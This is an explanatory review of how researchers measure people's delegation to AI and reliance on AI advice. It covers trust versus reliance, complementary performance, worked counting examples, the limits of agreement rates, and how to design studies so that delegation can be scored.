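# Measuring how well people delegate to AI and rely on its advice

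## What good delegation means and how it can be counted

Research on human–AI delegation examines how well people divide work between themselves and an AI system. They usually divide it item by item. For example, a radiologist may read one scan unaided and leave the next to the software, and a translator may keep the machine's version of one sentence and rewrite another. Over a few hundred items, these choices largely determine how good the combined work is. The field draws on older research into how people use automated equipment and how they take advice from one another, and it does not always use the terms it borrowed from them consistently.

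A single result is weak evidence of whether someone chose well when deciding to delegate. A person can delegate an item for good reasons and get a wrong answer, or delegate it carelessly and get a right one. Judging these choices requires many items and some knowledge of what the person and the AI would each have answered alone.

### Delegation and advice

Delegation means handing an item to the AI and letting its result count, usually without seeing that result first. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, gave 154 online workers a simple version of this choice. Each worker labelled 100 photographs. For each one, they could pick one of ten labels or press a button, shown among the labels, that passed the photograph to an image-recognition model. The model's answer then counted as the worker's own, though the worker never saw it. A correct answer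 earned the worker five cents, whether it came from the worker or the model.

When an AI gives advice, the person sees its answer and then decides. In the usual experiment, the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this design the judge–advisor system and first used it with human advisers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with 200 participants, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones.

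A delegator has less information than someone taking advice. They can look at the item, guess their own chance of getting it right and perhaps recall how accurate the AI is in general, but they cannot see the AI's answer before adopting it. Someone taking advice can check it, and can sometimes reach a new answer that is right when both their first answer and the advice were wrong. Delegation is easier to count because the final answer is always one that either the person or the AI produced alone.

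Studies define delegation differently. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates delegation from consultation, in which the person keeps the final decision, but it counts a programmer who sees a suggested line of code and accepts it unchanged as delegating. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) uses an even looser definition, which includes adopting an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little independent checking. Under the stricter definition, both are cases of taking advice, perhaps too readily. Figures on "delegation" from two studies may therefore not be comparable if people saw the AI's answer before deciding in one study but not in the other.

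With AI agents, delegation can also mean handing over an entire task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that this differs from taking advice because the system may also plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf. A whole task seldom has one right answer to score, so it is easier to work out how to count good delegation on single items first.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

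Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Schemmer and colleagues take this definition from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires that ask how far people agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI."

Reliance is the observable behaviour of following or overriding the AI's advice. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because nothing better is available, or may trust the adviser but reject a particular tip. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, half the participants saw the AI's advice with the words that had influenced it highlighted. Their average trust was almost the same as the other group's (4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale),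 but they switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct advice more often, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" to describe whether people followed the right advice, which can't be determined from a trust score or a count of how often they followed advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it and found three competing views. Ten of the experiments use what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and the rest is appropriate. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and count only items on which the person's first answer differed from the advice, scoring them with two ratios, relative AI reliance and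 relative self-reliance. The remaining two classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

The same event can count differently under these views. If a person answers correctly, then receives correct advice and keeps their answer, the traditional view treats this as appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already agreed with it. Excluding it seems sounder, though this discards a lot of data when the person and the AI are both good at the task.

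Schemmer and colleagues also apply the term "appropriate reliance" to the whole set of answers. In this sense, people rely appropriately if the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Neither of their two groups met this demanding standard, which most researchers call by a separate name.

### Complementary performance

Write H for the person's result alone, A for the AI's result alone and T for the team's. Complementary performance means

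T > max(H, A),

a team result better than either party's own. Some authors call this synergy. A weaker standard, T > H, asks only whether the AI helped the person, and the usual name for it is augmentation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) plotted 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks. The human-AI team beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of them (44%). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined 171 comparisons from newer experiments with generative AI and found that the average team performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than its better member alone.

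The 44% includes any positive difference, however small. Across all 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the average team was 0.23 standard deviations below its better member. Teams did well against the weaker standard of the person alone, with an advantage of 0.64 standard deviations in the 2024 data and 0.53 in the 2026 data. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that this may be the comparison that matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

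How well a team does compared with its stronger member depends a lot on whether that member is the person or the AI. In the 2024 data, teams did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was stronger, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. One experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis singles out, shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. A simpler reason may also be that someone who mostly sticks to their own answers loses little when they are the stronger party, and a lot when the AI is.

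The literature is large, but how far it applies to delegation is uncertain. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI supplied input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments fixed in advance which party would do which part of the work. In the 2026 data, experiments with some division of labour showed better team results, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory because those experiments may also differ from the others in other ways.

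The averages may also understate what teams can reach. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each item. Teams in those studies tended to do better relative to the better of the human or AI alone (0.12 standard deviations above it, compared with 0.17 below it in the other studies). The estimates are imprecise, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Still, a benefit from feedback is plausible, because people probably need to find out when an AI is wrong to learn when to use it.

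According to Fügener and colleagues, a team that delegates can beat its better member only if the two parties are good at different items, and whoever delegates recognises which items those are and acts on that knowledge. Counting items shows how much room each requirement leaves for the team to improve on its better member.

### A worked example: 100 items

Suppose we know how a person and an AI would each answer 100 two-choice questions alone. The person would get 70 right and the AI 80. The person delegates 50 of the questions without seeing the AI's answers and answers the other 50 alone.

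| Who would be right alone | Items | Delegated | Kept | Team correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Only the person | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 79 |

The team scores 60 + 7 + 12 = 79. On 70 of the 100 items, both parties are right or both are wrong, so who does the work affects the score only on the other 30. Compared with working alone, the person gained 12 items by passing them to the AI and lost 3 by delegating questions they would have answered correctly. The person's solo score was 70, so the team's score is 70 + 12 − 3 = 79.

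Some of the nine extra correct answers would have come from handing any 50 items to a stronger partner. If the person had picked the 50 at random, they would on average have kept 5 of the 10 items that only they get right and handed over 10 of the 20 that only the AI gets right. The team would then have averaged 60 + 5 + 10 = 75 correct answers. It actually scored 79, which suggests that the person could tell, to some extent, who was likely to be right. The size of that effect is uncertain with so few items, because scores from random picks have a standard deviation of about 2.7, and roughly one in ten would reach 79 or more by luck.

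Delegating all 100 items would have scored 80. Compared with that, the person gained 7 items the AI would have got wrong by keeping half the work, but lost 8 it would have got right, so the team scored 79. This was two items short of complementary performance, since a score of 80 would only have equalled the AI's.

Whether this person delegated well depends on the comparison. They sorted the items better than chance, but would have done better still by handing every item to the AI. Both can be true because the comparison with random choice tests the person's judgement about items, while the comparison with full delegation also depends on how strong the AI is. Suppose the person still hands over 3 in 10 of the items only they can do and 6 in 10 of those only the AI can do, but the two parties are equally strong, with 15 items of each kind. The team would then average 79.5, against 75 for either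 party alone, so the same judgement would beat full delegation. A negative average in a meta-analysis therefore does not by itself show that people choose badly.

The invented numbers are close to those from the photograph experiment of Fügener and colleagues, in which people working alone labelled 71.7% of the images correctly, the model 77%, and people who could delegate 74.0%. The gain over working alone was too small to be statistically reliable, but the shortfall against the model was reliable. On average, the people who could delegate would have earned more by delegating all 100 images. Yet people and the model did have different strengths. When the researchers let the model pass its least certain images to people instead, accuracy rose to 87%, not far below the 89.9% that the best possible allocation in hindsight would have given.

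Whether full delegation is a fair standard depends on what the person could have known. Fügener and colleagues told their workers how accurate the model was. Someone using an unfamiliar system has no such figure, so it may be sensible to try it on some items and keep others, even if delegating everything would have turned out better. The count also treats all errors as equal. If the 7 errors the person corrected were missed tumours and the 8 the person introduced were false alarms, few hospitals would prefer full delegation, despite its higher score of 80.

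## Why delegation rates and agreement rates do not show calibrated trust

A person's trust in an AI is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so many count how often people use the AI instead. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting the times people follow the AI's predictions. Such counts don't show which items people gave to the AI, and the team's score depends heavily on that.

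### Three rates

The delegation rate is the share of items that a person hands to the AI. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's answer. The switch rate is the share of items on which a person replaces their first answer with the AI's after seeing its advice.

In the 100-item example, the delegation rate is 50%. The agreement rate is 85%, because the 50 delegated answers match the AI's and so do 35 of the answers the person gave alone. But the person and the AI would have agreed on 70 of those 85 items without delegation, because with two choices per question they give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong. Someone who ignored the AI would therefore still have an agreement rate of 70%.

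This baseline rate of agreement also rises with skill. If a person and an AI are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of two-choice questions even if the person never sees the AI's answers. An expert may therefore appear to rely on the AI more than a beginner does because the expert and the AI are both usually right.

The switch rate avoids this problem if researchers count only the items on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Someone who answered before seeing the AI's advice and ended with the same final answers would have switched on 15 of the 30 disputed items, or 50%. Some definitions divide by all items instead, which would give 15%.

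*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) calculated its "switch percentage" with two different denominators in one experiment. It was a share of the items on which participants disagreed with the AI if they could see its prediction, and a share of all items if they had to delegate without seeing it. The two groups' percentages did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that the groups relied on the AI equally, because the percentages measure different things.

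Agreement rates and delegation rates are popular partly because a company can compute them from its usage logs, without knowing the correct answers or what each person would have answered alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI-assisted home search, proposes a "recommendation acceptance rate", the share of recommendations that users act on, for example by saving or touring a listing, without changing them. It recommends tracking this alongside users' ratings after a tour, because high acceptance followed by disappointment suggests that people rely on the AI too much.

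A better reason for using the rates is that they record what people did. Zhang and colleagues chose them because earlier work suggested that self-reported trust is a poor guide to behaviour. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) likewise treats the switch percentage as an objective measure of how trustworthy people find a system, and as a guide to calibrating their trust. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported an agreement rate and eight a switch rate, but neither rate accounts for whether the advice was correct.

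### When the agreement rate equals the AI's accuracy

Following an AI 80% of the time does not show calibrated trust, even if the AI is right 80% of the time. In the example, the person would reach an 80% agreement rate by delegating 10 of the 30 disputed items. The AI alone would be right on 20 of the 30 and the person alone on 10, so the person's final accuracy depends on which 10 they delegate.

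| Disputed items delegated | Agreement rate | Team correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that only the AI gets right | 80% | 80 |
| 10 chosen at random | 80% | 73.3 on average |
| 10 that only the person gets right | 80% | 60 |

The delegation rate is no more informative. Delegating any of the 70 undisputed items changes neither the score nor the agreement rate, so the delegation rate for each row of the table could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. At a delegation rate of 50%, as in the original example, the team could score anywhere from 60 to 90.

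With an agreement rate of 80%, this team can at best equal the AI. The AI makes 20 errors, but the person would make the same mistake on 10 of them, so the person could correct only the other 10 by keeping those items. Someone who agrees with the AI on 80 items disagrees with it on 20, and at least 10 of those disagreements must be mistakes. The best possible score here is 90, which requires an agreement rate of 90%.

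*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which people used an AI's predictions about as often as the AI was right. In the study, 208 online participants each assessed eight fact-checking claims with the help of an AI that was right on half of them. For each claim, participants could use the AI's prediction or choose to do more research. They used the prediction 54.6% of the time.

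Within that overall rate, participants used 73.4% of the AI's correct predictions and 35.7% of its incorrect ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. People who decided by tossing a coin would have had almost the same overall rate, but would have accepted about half of the incorrect predictions.

### How much an adherence rate reveals

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out which levels of accuracy are possible at each agreement rate, which they call adherence. Their framework covers two-choice decisions in which the person sees the AI's recommendation from the start and either follows or overrides it. Overriding a wrong recommendation makes the final decision right, and overriding a correct one makes it wrong. It follows that

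team accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides,

with each term a percentage of all items. In the running example, this gives 80 + 7 − 8 = 79.

The adherence rate determines how many recommendations a person overrides, but not how many of those overrides are correct. Suppose the AI is right on 70 of 100 items and the person follows it on 70. If the 30 overrides all fall on the AI's 30 errors, the team scores 100%. If they all fall on correct recommendations, it scores 70 − 30 = 40%. Scores in between are also possible, so a person whose adherence rate exactly matches the AI's accuracy could get a perfect result or do worse than guessing.

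Write A for the AI's accuracy, F for adherence and T for team accuracy, all in percent. The ranges that Schoeffer and colleagues derive then reduce to

|F + A − 100| ≤ T ≤ 100 − |F − A|.

The upper limit reaches 100% only when F equals A, so Schoeffer and colleagues call adherence below A under-reliance and adherence above A over-reliance. But an adherence rate equal to A is best only for someone who can pick out the AI's errors. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows 70% of the recommendations of a 70%-accurate AI, will on average be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of items, 12 points lower than if they had followed every recommendation.

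Adherence does support one firm conclusion when the AI's accuracy is known. To beat the AI, a person must make more correct overrides than wrong ones, and there can be no more correct overrides than there are AI errors. If the person overrides more than twice as many recommendations as the AI gets wrong, most of the overrides must be mistakes. The team therefore has to do worse than the AI whenever adherence is below

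2 × AI accuracy − 100%.

The threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time, 60% for one that is right 80% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. People whose adherence is above the threshold can beat the AI, but they may not. There is no upper threshold, since even someone who overrides only one recommendation in a hundred may have found a real error.

In the running example, the team needs more than 80% agreement to beat the AI, well above the 60% threshold. The framework assumes that the person could reverse any of the AI's errors, but a delegator who would make the same error alone cannot correct it. The threshold is therefore a minimum, and the agreement rate a team actually needs may be higher.

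Published results often make it possible to calculate all four counts: how often people followed correct advice, followed wrong advice, overrode correct advice and overrode wrong advice. On a two-choice task, the percentage of items on which people followed correct advice is (T + F + A − 100) / 2, where T is the percentage of final decisions that were correct, F is the percentage of recommendations followed, and A is the AI's accuracy in percent. Subtraction gives the other three. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in which participants followed 85.9% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time, and made the right decision on 61.5% of items. For every 100 items, they overrode about 4 wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones. They missed most of the AI's errors, and their overrides made them less accurate than if they had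 always followed it.

In a second experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues re-examined, explanations that drew attention to gendered features lowered adherence from 59.6% to 56.5%, closer to the AI's accuracy of 57.1%. Final accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.0%. The drop is small and may be noise, but final accuracy showed no improvement even though adherence looked better calibrated.

### Equal gains from opposite changes

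Accuracy reported without adherence is also ambiguous. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical interventions, such as two kinds of explanation. Before either intervention, people follow half the recommendations of a 70%-accurate AI and cannot tell which are right. The counts below are per 100 items.

| | No intervention | First intervention | Second intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
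| Correct advice followed | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct advice overridden | 35 | 40 | 10 |
| Adherence | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Both interventions raise accuracy by 10 points. The first leads people to catch every one of the AI's errors, but also to reject more than half of its correct advice. People given the second catch none of the errors, and their accuracy rises only because they follow the AI much more often. Measuring accuracy alone would make the two look equally effective, while measuring adherence alone might suggest that the first had made people distrust a good system. Later work distinguishes reliance loss, caused by using the AI too much or too little, from discrimination loss, caused by using it on the wrong items.

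Something close to the second pattern seems to have occurred in a study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations improved people's decisions. Zhang and colleagues re-read the study and noticed that participants had become more willing to accept the AI's predictions, correct or not. Accuracy still improved because the AI far outperformed the participants.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment shows that reliance can also become better targeted without improving accuracy. They asked 72 online workers to predict from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Working alone, the workers were right 65% of the time, while the AI was right 75% of the time. Showing them the AI's confidence in each prediction made them switch to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. By the usual standard this is better calibration, since the AI was more accurate in those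 cases, but final accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that the workers already agreed with most of the AI's confident predictions, and that when the AI was unsure, the workers' own answers were no better than the AI's.

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, to separate how well people choose which AI advice to follow from how much of it they follow. Q places the team's accuracy within the range possible at its level of adherence, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The first hypothetical intervention scores 1 and the second scores 0. They recommend Q for comparing studies that used different AI systems because, they argue, it does not depend on the AI's accuracy.

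That recommendation needs a correction for chance. When adherence is above the AI's accuracy, someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will on average score one minus that accuracy. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, this chance score is about 0.33, and participants with the first type of explanation scored 0.29. In the experiment on gendered features, it is about 0.43, and the group without explanations scored 0.53. Part of the difference between the two groups' scores therefore comes from the accuracy of the AI they worked with. Comparing each score with chance is more informative and suggests that only the second group could recognise some of the AI's errors.

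### Asking people instead

After participants had assessed the eight fact-checking claims, Warren and colleagues gave them a five-point questionnaire about their trust in the system and willingness to depend on it. The scores correlated with how often participants had used the AI's predictions (r = 0.425). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance", which fits its questions about willingness to depend on the AI. Even if it does measure reliance, the scores explain only 18% of the variation in how often participants used the predictions (the square of the correlation).

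The 18% figure should be treated with caution because it comes from a positive overall correlation, while both versions of the study report negative correlations within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall if the groups differ greatly, but these groups had similar trust scores and used the AI at similar rates. The most likely explanation is a sign error. Whatever the correct sign, the within-group correlations explain only 3% to 12% of the variation, so the questionnaire looks no better as a substitute for observing behaviour. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because a rate based on eight decisions is a rough measure of a person's habits.

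Questionnaires are much better at predicting answers to other questionnaires. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, a model that included ratings of trust and quality explained 82.9% of the variation in people's stated intention to rely on the advice. The 18% figure comes from a different task and statistical model, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a strong link between trust and intended reliance is poor evidence of a link between trust and actual reliance.

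The kind of trust researchers ask about also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people moved towards the AI's position. The effect was modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21.

Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. *Why not both?* (2023) asked participants after each of 16 predictions whether they trusted the model's prediction and whether they had relied on it to reach their own. When participants were confident in their own answer, their trust ratings were 5% higher and their reliance ratings 7.8% lower. This would make sense if confident participants who saw the model agree with them thought its prediction was right but didn't need it. An agreement rate would count those cases as reliance.

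*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between ratings and behaviour. In the first experiment, 123 students each discussed five two-choice questions about science, logic and probability with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group, and students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Students whose model had been wrong on all of the first four questions rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its answer to the fifth.

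In a second experiment, students did not learn the correct answers. Those with the always-wrong model rated it as making more mistakes than those with the always-right model rated theirs (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they adopted its final answer about as often (89% against 90%). The ratings tracked the AI's quality better than the behaviour did. A questionnaire can therefore pick up doubts that people do not act on, so it is worth using one alongside a behavioural measure.

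### Which claims the rates can support

Defenders of simple rates can point out that these rates are easy to collect and reveal changes that a single accuracy score would miss. The experiments by Jones and colleagues found such changes. When the always-right model disagreed with a student in the first experiment, the student adopted its answer 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. For the always-wrong model, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Without feedback, the rates did not change systematically.

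These comparisons support a causal claim because the researchers controlled the model's accuracy and assigned students to it at random. They can conclude that students adjusted their reliance to the model's record when they learned the correct answers, and they confirmed the role of feedback in a third experiment by assigning it at random too. In a company's logs, the system, the users and the tasks all change together, so the same change in a rate would have many possible explanations.

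Changing the questions alone can shift the rate. In the first experiment, the rate for the always-wrong model rose from 35% on the fourth question to 61% on the fifth. The researchers had picked the first four questions from those on which students felt most confident, and the fifth from those on which they felt least confident, so the rise probably doesn't mean that students had regained their trust. A company that sees its acceptance rate rise should check whether users have started bringing harder questions before concluding that they trust the product more.

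Even when a rate rises and falls sensibly with the AI's record, it does not show that people follow the right advice. In the third experiment, the final question was one that students had originally answered correctly and with high confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had talked with the model and received feedback, 67% of those with a previously reliable model adopted the wrong answer, compared with 21% of those with a previously unreliable one. Trusting an adviser more because of its good record is reasonable, but on this question it made students more likely to be wrong.

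From a delegation or agreement rate alone, researchers can tell how much people use an AI and, if the tasks and users stay similar, whether that use is changing. The same is true of the rate at which users approve an AI agent's actions. If researchers also know the AI's accuracy, they can check whether users follow its advice too rarely for the team to match that accuracy.

Researchers can't tell whether people rely on the right answers unless they know which of the AI's answers were correct, at least for a sample. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, recommends measuring separately how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In the 100-item example, the person's final answer matches the AI's on 72 of the 80 items the AI gets right (90%) and differs on 7 of the 20 it gets wrong (35%). Of the 13 AI errors that got through,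 the person would have made 10 without the AI.

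## Setting up a study so that delegation can be scored

To fill in a table like the one for the 100 items, researchers need the correct answer, the AI's solo answer and the person's solo answer for every item. They can get the AI's answers by running the same version of the model on every item, including those the person keeps. The person's answers are harder to get because someone who hands over an item normally leaves no record of how they would have answered it.

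### Getting the person's solo answers

In the usual advice experiment, called a sequential design, people answer each item once before seeing the advice and once after. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. It gives researchers a solo answer for every person and item. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers can use those answers to work out how well an ideal decision-maker would do by combining what the person and the AI each know.

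The drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's output is that they may anchor on their first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (a concurrent design). The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it, and then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Some of this caution was sensible, since only about half of the findings the AI flagged were present. Reopening a finished form also takes effort, so anchoring may not be the whole explanation.

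When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. Asking for a first answer seems to lower reliance, the behaviour the study is meant to measure. There were few radiologists, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions have no separate first answer. A loan officer may open a file that already contains a risk score, and a radiologist may open a scan that the software has already marked. Forcing them to decide first would change the job and take up some of the time the AI is meant to save. A concurrent design is closer to such work, but researchers can't see who changed their answer. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) use a cognitive model to infer people's reliance without a first answer,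 though the result depends on the model's assumptions. In live systems, random audits can recover some of the missing answers.

Asking for the solo answer first is especially awkward when studying delegation. The person has already done the work, so handing the item over saves no effort, and they know more about its difficulty than people usually do when they delegate. It is better to record the choice to delegate or not first and collect the solo answer later.

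A separate session avoids anchoring within a single sitting, but people may remember the items or improve with practice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used three designs with 227 radiologists, each with a different weakness:

| Design | Radiologists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients with and without AI | 159 | No comparison of the same person on the same patient |
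| Same patients with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart | 33 | Radiologists may remember patients or the AI's predictions |
| Same patients, first without AI and then with it | 35 | A second look may help even without AI |

In the second design, radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions when they could see them, but not towards predictions they had seen in an earlier session. This suggests that the two weeks between sessions were long enough for them to forget. The researchers found no effect of order on the quality of diagnoses, although the radiologists got faster.

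Participants also drop out when the gap between sessions is long. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) randomised the order of its two sessions and held them 28 days apart, and 17 of 68 people missed the second. If the busiest or least confident people drop out, those who remain may delegate differently from the original sample.

People also answer inconsistently from one day to the next. If someone ignores the AI but changes their answer to one in ten two-choice questions between sessions, they will seem to have switched to the AI's answer on a tenth of the items where they first disagreed with it. Having some participants repeat the unaided session would show how much switching to expect without advice.

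The remaining option is a comparison group that works without the AI. This avoids both anchoring and repeated items, and for delegation it lets researchers estimate more than the average solo score. Suppose people in the comparison group correctly answer an average of 10 items that the AI gets wrong, while people who can delegate keep and correctly answer an average of 7 such items. If the two groups are alike, the delegators must have handed over an average of about 3 items that they would have got right and the AI got wrong, as in the 100-item example.

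This calculation assumes that people do equally well on the items they keep whether or not they delegate the others, which may be false if delegating leaves more time for the rest. It also gives only group averages, so researchers can't say which individuals delegated well. And it takes many participants, because differences in skill between people add noise. Agarwal and colleagues ruled out a purely between-group design because it would have needed too many radiologists, who are expensive to recruit.

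Even a good baseline can go out of date if people learn from the AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a pair of experiments with novices diagnosing lung cancer, handled this by randomising AI help during training separately from AI help during the task. In the second experiment, one group had the AI for the first 15 cases and then worked without it for another 15. A group like this lets researchers check whether people's solo ability has changed.

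### Choosing the items

Only disputed items show how well someone delegates, so researchers may want to include extra AI errors. But this changes the situation people face. Suppose they rebuild the 100-item set so that the AI gets 40 items wrong instead of 20, and the person delegates each type of item as often as before.

| | Original set | Set with extra AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed items | 30 | 35 |
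| AI alone | 80 | 60 |
| Person alone | 70 | 65 |
| Team | 79 | 68 |

The team now outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, although the person's judgement has not improved. The best strategy for someone who cannot tell the items apart has also changed, from delegating everything in the original set to delegating nothing in the new one.

If researchers know how they sampled the items, they can weight the results to match the mix of items found in practice. Here, each item the AI got wrong would count as half an item and each one it got right as four-thirds, which returns the team's score to 79. However, weighting makes estimates less precise and cannot correct for changes in behaviour. People who notice that the AI is often wrong will probably delegate less, so the weighted score will reflect how they treat a 60%-accurate AI rather than the 80%-accurate one they would actually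 use.

Another approach is to add disputed items of both kinds. In a set of 100 items, for example, the person and the AI might both get 40 right, only the AI might get another 40 right, and only the person might get the other 20 right. This set has 60 disputed items, and the AI still scores 80%. But the person's solo score falls to 60%, so delegating everything becomes more attractive. Researchers also need a pilot study to guess which items people will find hard.

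Some researchers plant the errors themselves. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* altered the AI's results so that 12 of 90 chest X-rays had a wrong result. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI entirely. Both methods let researchers control the number of errors precisely, but real errors often have visible causes, such as a blurred image, which people can use to decide which cases to handle themselves. Errors planted at random lack those clues, and planting obvious errors makes the task too easy.

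The "correct" answer to a hard item may also be doubtful. Fogliato and colleagues deliberately included more X-rays on which experts had disagreed, and took the majority view as correct. On a disputed two-choice item, a mistake in the reference answer causes a good delegation to be scored as bad, or the reverse, so it is worth recalculating the scores using only items with a clear reference answer.

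### Information, feedback and pay

Researchers can control what participants know about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists performance figures and 50 example cases with the AI's output, then tested their understanding before the study began. If a study includes extra AI errors, researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants the AI's usual accuracy or its accuracy on the chosen items, which is the only figure that is true of the participants' task.

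Feedback after each item may make a study more like long-term use, but it also makes later choices depend on earlier ones, so a single average can hide a large change over the session. Feedback between sessions can make it unclear what caused a change in performance. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 32 pathology professionals examined 48 images unaided, received a report on their errors, and returned three months later to use the AI, so any improvement could come from the AI, the report or both.

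The payment scheme can also change a participant's best strategy. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how such studies pay participants, found that the most common bonuses are performance-based. One scheme it quotes paid $5 to participants whose accuracy exceeded 65%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a participant could delegate everything and probably collect the bonus, so they would have little reason to look for the AI's errors. A small payment for each correct result gives participants a reason to think about every item.

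Paying only for correct results may still leave people little reason to work an item out themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses for independent effort, including one set so that solving everything alone would pay as well as always following the AI. With such bonuses, the choice that pays best may no longer be the most accurate, so a low accuracy score may mean only that people responded sensibly to the payments.

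### A study of contextual information

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, addressed several of these problems in one design. They asked 240 online participants to judge from the age, education, occupation and working hours of people in the United States whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw 12 profiles drawn at random from a set of 60.

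The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could look up how income varied with each characteristic, such as education. A second could look up how often the AI was right for people with each characteristic. A third had both kinds of information, and a fourth had neither.

For each profile, participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to the task, then chose whether to delegate. After making all 12 choices, they classified all the profiles themselves in a new order, including the ones they had delegated. They earned five pence whenever the party they had chosen was right, and another five pence for each profile they classified correctly. The second bonus gave them a reason to try on the profiles they had delegated.

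Teams were 7.2 percentage points more accurate when participants had both kinds of information than when they had neither. Income information alone added 1.7 points and AI information alone added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. No group achieved complementary performance.

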